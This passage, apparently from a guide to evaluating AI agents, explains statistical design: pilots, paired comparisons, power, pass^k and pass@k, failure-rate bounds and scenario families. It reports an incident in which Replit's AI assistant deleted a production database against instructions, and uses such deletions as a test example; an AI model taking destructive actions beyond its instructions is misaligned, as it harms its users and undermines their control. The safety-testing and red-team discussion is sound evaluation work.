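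Medical researchers call this kind of recalculation an internal pilot. Rutterford and colleagues report that it is less common in trials with clusters, and that nobody knows at what stage an early estimate of the ICC becomes stable enough to rely on. Messing is more optimistic about small pilots, which always identified the most useful change to the design in his simulations under the default settings. Identifying that change is easier than estimating rho precisely, and it is often all that a tester needs.

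When the set of scenarios is fixed, the tester also uses the pilot to decide which scenarios need more runs, but the pilot results can be misleading. A scenario with a 90% success probability passes all five pilot runs 59% of the time. If the tester then assumes its variance is zero and stops running it, its recorded success rate is 100%. To avoid zero variances, the tester can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each scenario's pilot results when allocating runs, so that five out of five counts as six out of seven.

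Stopping early on scenarios with uniform results also biases the scores. Suppose the tester adds ten runs only where the five pilot runs had mixed results, then calculates each scenario's rate from all its runs. The average estimate is about 94% for a scenario with a true rate of 90%, and about 6% for one with a true rate of 10%. These errors cancel in a balanced set, but an agent that passes most scenarios would get too high a score. The simplest remedy is to give every scenario at least one or two new runs after the pilot and calculate its rate from the new runs alone. The tester should then average the scenario rates rather than pool runs across scenarios, since pooling would give the most weight to the scenarios with the least certain outcomes.

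## How many scenarios and runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

Testers often run a test to choose between two agents, so they need to estimate the difference between two success rates. Both agents should face the same scenarios, because a hard scenario then lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Suppose a second agent takes the six-scenario test, again with five runs per scenario and invented results.

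| Scenario | First agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 80% | −20 |
| C | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| D | 40% | 100% | +60 |
| E | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mean | 56.7% | 66.7% | +10 |

Because both agents faced the same six scenarios, the tester can use the difference between them on each scenario as the data. The six differences have a standard deviation of 27.6 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 11.3 points for the 10-point average difference. If the second agent had faced six other scenarios, with equally varied results, the standard error would combine both agents' population errors, 17.4 and 18.4 points, to give √(17.4² + 18.4²) = 25.3 points. Using the same scenarios therefore cuts the standard error by more than half, though 11.3 points is still too large to say which agent would do better on new scenarios.

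The variance of one scenario's observed difference has two parts:

1. The true difference, p_i for one agent minus p_i for the other, varies from scenario to scenario. Its variance, ω², is the sum of the two agents' between-scenario variances minus twice the covariance of their success probabilities. The more the agents agree on which scenarios are hard, the smaller ω² is.
2. Each observed rate also contains run noise (the within-scenario variance divided by the number of runs). The two agents' runs are independent of each other, so both amounts of noise add up and pairing doesn't reduce them.

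Dividing the total by the number of scenarios gives the variance of the mean difference. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), for example, ran each set-up three times on each task, averaged the three runs, took the difference between set-ups for each task, and calculated the standard error from those 93 or 100 differences.

### The smallest detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios a paired comparison needs:

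n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/r_A + σ_B²/r_B) / δ²

- δ is the true difference in mean success rate that the tester wants to detect.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average within-scenario variances of agents A and B, and r_A and r_B are their runs per scenario.
- α is the probability of a false alarm when the agents are equally good. The tester declares a difference when the result is more than z_α/2 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 for an α of 5%.
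- β is the probability of missing a true difference of size δ, so power is 1 − β. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, because the true difference must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold for 80% of results to clear it.

With these usual choices, a test can reliably detect a difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n scenarios, the smallest detectable difference is therefore 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/r_A + σ_B²/r_B)/n].

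Miller's example has 198 questions and two models whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each model's within-scenario variance averages 1/6. He sets ω² to 1/9. With one run per question, the sum in the formula is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9, and the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question would lower it to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

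Miller's example contains a slip. He says the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, but his ω² of 1/9 fits a correlation of one-third. Each probability has a variance of 1/12, so with a correlation of 0.5 the covariance is 1/24 and ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With this value, ten runs lower the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so repeats help slightly more than he claims. The same slip affects his estimate of how many questions it takes to detect a 3-point difference when there is no run noise, which should be 727 instead of 969. He bases his advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions on the 969 figure.

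When each agent runs once per scenario, the tester can count the scenarios on which exactly one agent succeeded. If the agents are equally good, each of these is equally likely to favour either one. Significance at the 5% level takes at least six such scenarios, all favouring the same agent, because a five-out-of-five result for either agent would happen 6% of the time by chance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares ways to make agents more reliable, applies this to tests with 60 tasks, where an observed improvement must be at least six tasks, or 10%, to reach significance. A method that fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would reach it only 7.9% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require 157 tasks. Miller's formula, an approximation that assumes a bell curve, gives a similar figure of about 150.

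### Repeats help more in a comparison

For a single agent in Miller's example, repeats can reduce the standard error by at most 42%. For the difference between two agents with a correlation of 0.5, only a fifth of the variance comes from differences between scenarios, so repeats can reduce the standard error by up to 55%.

If both agents have an intraclass correlation of rho, and their success probabilities have a correlation of c, variation between scenarios accounts for a share rho(1 − c)/(1 − c × rho) of the variance in the difference between their results. With a rho of 0.5 and a c of 0.8, that share is one-sixth. When a scenario costs $500 and a run costs $5, the best number of runs per scenario for one agent with that rho is ten. To compare two agents, the tester replaces rho with one-sixth and $5 with $10, because every repeat now means running both agents. The best number then rises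 to about 16 runs of each agent per scenario.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared noise from the choice of questions with noise from repeated runs for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the question component of the standard error was typically less than half the run component. On SWE-Bench-Verified, it was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. One version led the other by 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis with one run per task, and by 3.5 standard errors after averaging over five successive stages of training.

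Wang also offers a rule of thumb for published scores with one run per question, which is that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is either model's success rate. By this rule, if two agents each solve about half of 500 tasks, their scores would need to differ by 4.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference would need to be 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

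Pairing sometimes leaves more variance between scenarios. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, 36 tasks had 13 paired runs each, and the design effect for the differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. That implies intraclass correlations from 0.12 to 0.95. At 0.95, 13 pairs on a task gave hardly more information than one. The original plan included a calculation of how many pairs to run but not how many tasks, and the paper concludes that only more tasks would have raised the statistical power.

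*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit on what repetition can achieve, but its unit is a series of revisions rather than a scenario. In each of 27 independent series, a language model repeatedly revised the software around an agent. The smallest detectable gain was about 6.4 points, and unlimited repeats of each version would have lowered it only to about 5.9, because the series differed so much from one another.

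If a change makes an agent slightly better at everything, ω² probably stays small and repeats are useful. If it fixes some scenarios and breaks others, ω² is large and the tester needs more scenarios. A pilot can show which case applies, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin for the uncertainty of the pilot's variance estimate. The tester estimates ω² by subtracting both agents' run noise from the variance of the observed differences, which gives 0.076 − 0.037 = 0.039 in the six-scenario example. The subtraction matters a lot when the agents are similar. With five runs per question on MATH500, Wang found that estimates without it were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

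### Nine passes or 36

Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculated the required number of runs from the standard deviation of an agent's score over ten passes through 500 tasks. This was 0.7 points for the least variable of their twelve configurations, 1.5 for the median and 1.8 for the most variable. The table gives the number of passes each agent needs for 80% power at the 5% level.

| True improvement | Deviation 0.7 points | Deviation 1.5 points | Deviation 1.8 points |
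|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of passes needed is 2 × (2.80 × deviation/improvement)², rounded up, so halving the improvement quadruples the number of passes. At the median deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9,000 runs for the two agents together, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36,000.

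If the standard deviation were a quarter higher or lower than 1.5, which ten scores can't rule out, the number of passes needed would be 56 or 20 instead of 36. Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of the deviation. Wang simulated five passes through 100 questions that were all coin tosses, and the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the share of tasks with mixed results put the within-scenario variance between 0.075 and 0.100. With that variance, a 2-point difference would take six to eight passes instead of nine, and a 1-point difference would take 24 to 32 instead of 36.

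Bjarnason and colleagues use an unpaired test, but pairing would not improve it here because they treat the 500 tasks as a fixed set. Their formula is Miller's with ω² set to zero, so it compares the agents only on those tasks, not on new ones.

A test can show which agent is better on a set of tasks without giving much evidence about which is better on the population. Suppose that neither agent's results vary from run to run, and that only the first agent solves 50 of the 500 tasks and only the second solves another 40. One pass shows that the first agent is 2 percentage points better on this set. But if the agents were equally good on the population, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. More passes would add no evidence, because they would repeat the same results.

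The next table shows the smallest detectable difference for agents with a deviation of 1.5 points. The true difference between agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points for the "similar" agents and 24 points for the "less similar" agents. These standard deviations match the ratios of one-sixth and one-half that Wang reports.

| Runs per task | These 500 tasks | New tasks, similar agents | New tasks, less similar agents |
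|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 36 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| No limit | 0 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

With one run per task, the distinction hardly matters, because most of the noise comes from variation between runs. With nine runs, the fixed-set figure is still roughly right for two versions of the same agent, but it is much too optimistic for the less similar pair. Detecting a 2-point difference between those two on new tasks would take about 1,600 tasks with nine runs each. If the true differences between two agents on individual tasks have a standard deviation above 16 points, 500 tasks can't reliably reveal a 2-point difference on the population of tasks, however many times the agents run.

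On small benchmarks, there is a wider gap between the smallest difference detectable on the benchmark's own tasks and the smallest detectable on new tasks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 attempts 89 tasks five times. If two agents succeed about half the time, with a rho of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.75 between their success probabilities, the smallest detectable difference is 5.9 points on those tasks but 10 points on new ones. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for giving confidence intervals that account only for run noise.

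### More than two agents

A tester who compares every pair of agents at the 5% significance level will find some differences by chance. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 101 agents on its leaderboard when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected the data, which makes 5,050 pairs. If all the agents were equally good, about 250 pairs would appear to differ.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all the models share, and a remainder. A repeated-measures analysis of variance removes the question effect and tests whether the models differ at all. With two models, it gives the same result as a paired test. If the agents run each scenario several times, the tester can average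 each agent's runs of a scenario before the analysis.

If the overall test finds a difference, the next step is to compare pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. Holm's method uses the same divided threshold for the clearest difference and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. Tukey's test is designed to compare all pairs when every model has answered every question.

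In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 questions, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19% of the time without a correction for multiple comparisons and 4% of the time with the Bonferroni correction. He then compared six real models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034 in another reasonable analysis, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so it is best to treat that pair as undecided.

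Agents at the top of a leaderboard are especially hard to tell apart because their scores are similar. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-Bench-Verified. Treating each pair separately and ignoring gaps of less than 2 points, he found a stable winner in five pairs. He found none when he used intervals that account for all 45 comparisons at once. He works through the example of two agents that scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a gap of two tasks.

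A range of ranks would describe such results better than a single position. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calculates an agent's highest possible rank as one plus the number of agents that are demonstrably better, and its lowest as the total number of agents minus the number that are demonstrably worse. If one of ten agents is demonstrably better than the agent in question and two are demonstrably worse, its rank is from 2 to 8.

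Mandujano Reyes gives no sample-size formula for more than two models, but a tester can adapt Miller's by using the Bonferroni threshold for α. Comparing all 15 pairs of six agents then takes about 1.8 times as many scenarios as a single comparison, and comparing all 45 pairs of ten agents takes about 2.1 times as many. If five new agents are compared only with the current one, there are five comparisons instead of 15, and the test needs about 1.5 times as many scenarios as a single comparison. Testers can therefore use fewer scenarios if they decide in advance which comparisons matter.

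For the overall test, Mandujano Reyes recommends simulation. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, shows how to do this with simr, a package for the statistical software R. The researcher fits a model to existing data, uses simr to generate 200 new data sets from it, and counts how many give a significant result. Repeating this with different numbers of scenarios and runs shows which designs have enough power.

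## When are many runs of a few scenarios the better choice?

Many runs of a few scenarios are better when a tester wants to know how an agent performs on one particular scenario, or whether it succeeds every time. A tester can't learn either from running a thousand scenarios once each. New scenarios are usually more useful than repeats for estimating an average over a target population.

### The rate in one important scenario

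*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A company worried about a similar failure could recreate the situation as a test scenario and run its own agent through it many times to measure how often it does the same.

For a margin of d either side of the estimate, with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

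r = 1.96² × p_i(1 − p_i)/d²

runs of the scenario. With p_i near 0.5 and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or 96 runs.

| Success probability | Runs for ±10 points | Runs for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 20% or 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 138 |

These numbers depend on the runs being independent once p_i is known, so the tester should reset the environment before each run and spread the runs over several days.

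Many runs of one scenario can be very expensive. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which includes the Anthropic model's results on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

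If an agent completes three of ten attempts, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its success probability runs from 7% to 65%. An agent at the lower limit would complete three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, as rarely as one at the upper limit would complete three or fewer. Narrowing the margin of error to ±10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts and up to 8 billion tokens.

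The interval applies only to The Last Ones, with AISI's tools and token limit. That network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The same version of the model failed to complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower". More attempts at The Last Ones would narrow the interval but would not show how well the model would do on a third network.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The mean is 45%, but readers can infer almost nothing about a wider population of scenarios from only two. With two data points, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval rises to 12.7, so the interval would extend 190 percentage points either side of the mean. AISI excludes the two networks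 from its estimates of the length of tasks models can complete because it has only two.

The rise from three completions to six is also weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, nine completions in 20 attempts would be split between them at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Detecting a difference between completion rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power takes about 40 attempts per version. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that it is better.

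Partial scores give more information than a count of completed runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them. But an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps, so ten attempts at 32 steps give less information than 320 independent trials would.

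Ten attempts are enough if the aim is to find out whether the agent can do something at all. One genuine completion shows that it can under the conditions of the test. The result is much less conclusive if the agent never succeeds. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a success probability of up to 26%.

### Every time, or at least once

The success rate over many scenarios doesn't show whether an agent will do the same thing twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. Customers would want the right answer every time, but a programmer whose test suite recognises a correct patch may need only one good attempt out of several.

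Two measures describe these needs. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a scenario succeed, averaged over scenarios, or the mean of p_i^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. If scenario i has c_i successes in r runs, the estimates that Bjarnason and colleagues use are

- pass^k: the average over scenarios of C(c_i, k)/C(r, k)
- pass@k: the average over scenarios of 1 − C(r − c_i, k)/C(r, k)

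where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Scenario C in the six-scenario test had four successes in five runs. Six of its ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimate for k = 2 is 0.6. Over all six scenarios, pass^2 is 45% and pass@2 is 68%. Squaring the observed rates would give 47% for pass^2, which is too high on average because run-to-run luck inflates the squares.

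Both estimates require at least k runs of each scenario, but not many more. A tester who wants pass^5 for a target population should run many scenarios five times each rather than a few scenarios hundreds of times.

For two runs, the link to the intraclass correlation is exact. Pass^2 is the mean of p_i², or mu² + Var(p_i), and Var(p_i) is rho × mu(1 − mu), so

pass^2 = mu² + rho × mu(1 − mu).

The chance of at least one success in two runs is 2mu minus the chance that both runs succeed, where mu is the mean success rate. Three agents with the same mean success rate of 70% can therefore differ a great deal in how likely they are to succeed at least once in two runs.

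| Rho | Both runs succeed (pass^2) | At least one succeeds (pass@2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

When rho is 0, a retry often succeeds after a failure and can fail after a success, whereas when rho is 1, a retry always gives the same result as the first run.

Mu and rho are not enough to determine the chance of a longer streak of successes. Suppose half of the scenarios have a success probability of 90% and half 10%, like the bag of coins earlier. In a second set, 32% of the scenarios always succeed, 32% always fail and 36% succeed half the time. Both sets have a mean of 50% and a rho of 0.64, but the chance of 20 successes in a row is 6% in the first set and 32% in the second. To tell the sets apart, the tester has to distinguish scenarios that succeed 90% of the time from those that always succeed. Ten runs per scenario won't reliably do this,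 because a scenario with a 90% success probability passes all ten 35% of the time.

The earlier figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym were 34.4% for one try and 15.5% for five successes in five tries. If its first try succeeded, the next four would all succeed only 45% of the time (15.5 / 34.4). The same calculation gives 77% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

Retrying helps only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Bay and Yearick show that choosing the most common answer doesn't solve this, because on some problems that answer is wrong and more attempts make it more likely to be chosen. Without a reliable checker, pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate users would get. But pass@k can be the right measure for misuse, since an attacker who breaks into a network knows which attempt worked.

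### Is consistency improving?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University, is the largest recent comparison among the studies here. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on the 165 GAIA questions and on 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark, leaving out the other 24 because of errors in them. They set the temperature to 0 for models where it was adjustable.

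Outcome consistency, or how often repeated runs agree, was low for every model. According to Princeton's online summary, the gap between pass@k and pass^k was substantial for all of them. The researchers also combined consistency, robustness to small changes and the accuracy of the agent's confidence into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score increased moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy kept rising.

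Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. That may be right, but the measure could produce the same pattern even if it isn't, because a model that reliably fails a task also scores as consistent. Pass^k avoids this problem by counting only successes. However, it also rises with the mean success rate, so the two need to be reported together.

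Consistency matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. The researchers argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable as an unattended system. If it failed on the same 10% of tasks every time, its owner could send those tasks elsewhere. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs. The study used only one set of agent software per benchmark, and the researchers note that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

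### Zero failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without once doing something dangerous. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For N independent trials, this means solving (1 − u)^N = 0.05, which gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

or roughly 3/N when N is large. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated control policies, uses the same formula with a 10% chance in place of 5%, and finds that about 45 clean episodes put the failure rate below 5%.

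If the 1,000 runs used 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, N is 1,000 and the bound is 0.3%. If they used ten random scenarios 100 times each, the bound depends on why failures happen. When failure depends wholly on the scenario, repeating a scenario adds no information, so N is ten and the bound is 26%. When every scenario has the same failure rate, the bound is again 0.3%. After a clean result, the tester can't tell which case applies, because there are no failures to estimate a correlation from. The safe figure is 26%, which holds for any mixture of the two.

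The table shows how likely each design is to find a failure that happens in 1% of runs on average.

| How the failures occur | 1,000 scenarios, once each | 10 scenarios, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Every time, in 1% of scenarios | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10% of the time, in 10% of scenarios | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1% of the time, in every scenario | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Running many scenarios once each is never worse for finding out whether the average failure rate in a population is low, but you learn almost nothing about any particular scenario. If an agent deletes the production database in 2% of runs of one scenario, a single run will pass 98% of the time, while 100 runs will catch the deletion 87% of the time. If all 100 runs were clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on that scenario's failure rate would be about 3%.

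Even 100 trials can be too few to distinguish low failure rates. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required a robot skill to finish 100 test episodes without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass this test 37% of the time. Two versions of a skill for placing a phone on a stand had zero aborts and one abort, so one passed and the other failed on nearly identical evidence. The researchers then tested four borderline skills on 300 more layouts each. All four succeeded 96% to 97% of the time, but their abort rates fell into three groups (near zero, about 1%, and 3% to 4%).

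A clean result is also less reassuring when the possible failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful replies is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. The calculation assumes approximately independent trials, so it would not apply to ten prompts run 52 times each.

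Published safety results don't always make clear whether the runs covered many scenarios or repeated a few. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. The paper calculates how many trials a given guarantee needs, and it warns against treating such runs as independent trials in that calculation. A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer chose the scenarios and how many times the agent ran each one.

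A developer can fix the failures found in testing, which leaves the kinds that nobody has seen yet. The classic Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs produced four kinds of failure once each, the estimate would be 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound for this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. With an ordinary bound, a developer who keeps checking is more likely to stop on a result that is low only by chance.

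On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than the Good–Turing bounds they compared it with, including one that is valid only if the data are checked once. Their basic method requires independent draws from the situations the agent will meet after release. They extend it to draws from a different mix of tasks, but not to repeated runs of a few scenarios. This is a strong argument for testing more scenarios when the kind of failure is unknown.

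### Forecasting failures that never appeared

Even a bound of 0.3% may be far too high for a widely used agent. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. Ordinary tests are too small to observe such a rate, so several groups use repeated runs to estimate it indirectly.

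*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines breadth and depth by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, then examining how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. A prompt that produces no harmful output when run once may still produce a harmful output once in 100 runs, a warning sign that untested prompts may do so more often.

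Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives a highest probability of about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

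When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments, they read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which isn't possible with an agent that takes many steps. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

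A forecast that depends on ten prompts is sensitive to which prompts were in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Their method is promising for estimating how risk grows with use, but their results are not yet evidence that it works for long agent runs.

Other methods take many samples from a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful output 95% of the time. The researchers instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often. To correct for the change, they weight each output by its probability under the original model divided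 by its probability under the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, would probably be less stable for an agent, because the weight multiplies together a ratio for every token in a long run.

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for others. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts.

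### Changing one detail

Repeated runs are also the most direct way to find out why an agent does something. Suppose a tester suspects that an agent sometimes deletes a database because the database's name contains the word "test". The tester makes a second version of the scenario, changing only the name to one without that word, and runs both versions many times in random order so that temporary problems, such as a slow server, affect both alike. If the agent deletes the database in 50% of runs with the word and 30% without it, about 90 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 50% and 40%, the same chance of detection requires about 385 runs of each.

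AISI tested a change of this kind by removing a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in one set of hacking challenges. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed, so the limit had evidently held it back there. The other five tasks couldn't have shown an improvement, because the agent already had a perfect score on them. A tester looking for an effect should therefore choose scenarios where the results have room to move in the expected direction.

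An experiment in one scenario can show that a change has an effect there, but estimating how common the effect is requires more scenarios. If the effect appears in all of three randomly drawn scenarios, the tester can be 95% confident only that it occurs in at least 37% of the population. If it appears in ten out of ten, the bound rises to 74%, by the same calculation that gave the 26% bound for failures. Effects can also differ between agents, as the effect of temperature did between DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2.

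An experiment with many scenarios and few runs of each can miss effects that more runs per scenario would reveal. The Princeton researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and altered the format of tool interfaces, then compared average accuracy with the original. Most models lost little accuracy from the faults and new formats, but rewording hurt some much more than others. If a new wording raised success by 20 percentage points on half the tasks and lowered it by 20 on the other half, the average would show no change. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference on a single task can be as high as 32 points, so the results for individual tasks wouldn't reveal the pattern either.

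A tester who doesn't know where an effect will appear can run both versions a few times on many scenarios, then do more runs of the scenarios with the largest differences. Only the new runs should count towards the estimate, as after a pilot, because the first differences were probably large partly by luck.

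## When do two scenarios count as different?

The calculations so far have treated every new scenario as an independent draw from the target population, but many test sets don't meet that assumption. A realistic scenario takes a long time to write, so a tester may write a few stories and have a language model turn each into dozens of versions, with new names, new wording or another language. If an agent fails one version because it misunderstands an accounting rule the story depends on, it will probably fail most of the others too. Scenarios built from the same template, source or story form a scenario family, and their success probabilities tend to be similar.

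For estimating a mean success rate, two scenarios are fully different only if, once the overall mean is known, the agent's success probability on one doesn't help predict its success probability on the other. Apparent similarity is a poor guide to this. Two long emails with hardly a word in common can pose the same difficulty, and changing one number in a spreadsheet can turn an easy task into a hard one. It is better to check whether the agent's results agree more within a family of scenarios than between families.

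### A third level of variance

With families, the success probability of a scenario has three parts: the overall mean mu, a deviation that the whole family shares, and a deviation of the scenario's own. Let rho_F be the share of the total variance that lies between families and rho_S the share that lies between scenarios of the same family. The rest, 1 − rho_F − rho_S, is run-to-run luck. For a test with m families of equal size, n scenarios in total and r runs of each:

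1. Every run in a family shares the family's deviation, so only the number of families averages it out. It contributes rho_F/m.
2. Each scenario's own deviation is a separate draw, so it contributes rho_S/n.
3. Luck is separate in every run, so it contributes (1 − rho_F − rho_S)/(nr).

Adding these and multiplying by the variance of a single run gives

Var(mean) = mu(1 − mu) × [rho_F/m + rho_S/n + (1 − rho_F − rho_S)/(nr)].

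Two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of rho_F + rho_S, the rho of the earlier sections. Runs of two different scenarios from one family have a correlation of rho_F. If every family has only one scenario, m equals n and the formula reduces to the two-level one.

Suppose a tester has 200 variants of eight base stories, 25 of each, and runs every variant once. The mean success rate is 50%, so the variance of a single run is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares of that variance are 0.3 between stories, 0.2 between variants of a story and 0.5 between runs. The variance of the mean is then 0.25 × (0.3/8 + 0.2/200 + 0.5/200) = 0.01025, which gives a standard error of 10.1 percentage points. Treating the variants as 200 independent scenarios would give 3.5 points. The 200 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 24 independent runs would.

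| Stories | Variants in total | Runs of each variant | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 10.1 points |
| 8 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 9.8 points |
| 8 | 800 | 1 | 800 | 9.8 points |
| 8 | No limit | 1 | No limit | 9.7 points |
| 40 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 5.2 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Generating another 600 variants would hardly help, but spreading the original 200 over 40 stories would halve the standard error.

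Measuring the correlation between repeated runs doesn't reveal the problem. If the tester ran each variant twice, the estimate of rho would be about 0.5, and the two-level formula would give a standard error of 3.1 points for the 400 runs, although the true figure would still be 10.0. It is safer to average the results for each story and treat the eight averages as the data. With eight data points, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 24 points either side of the mean.

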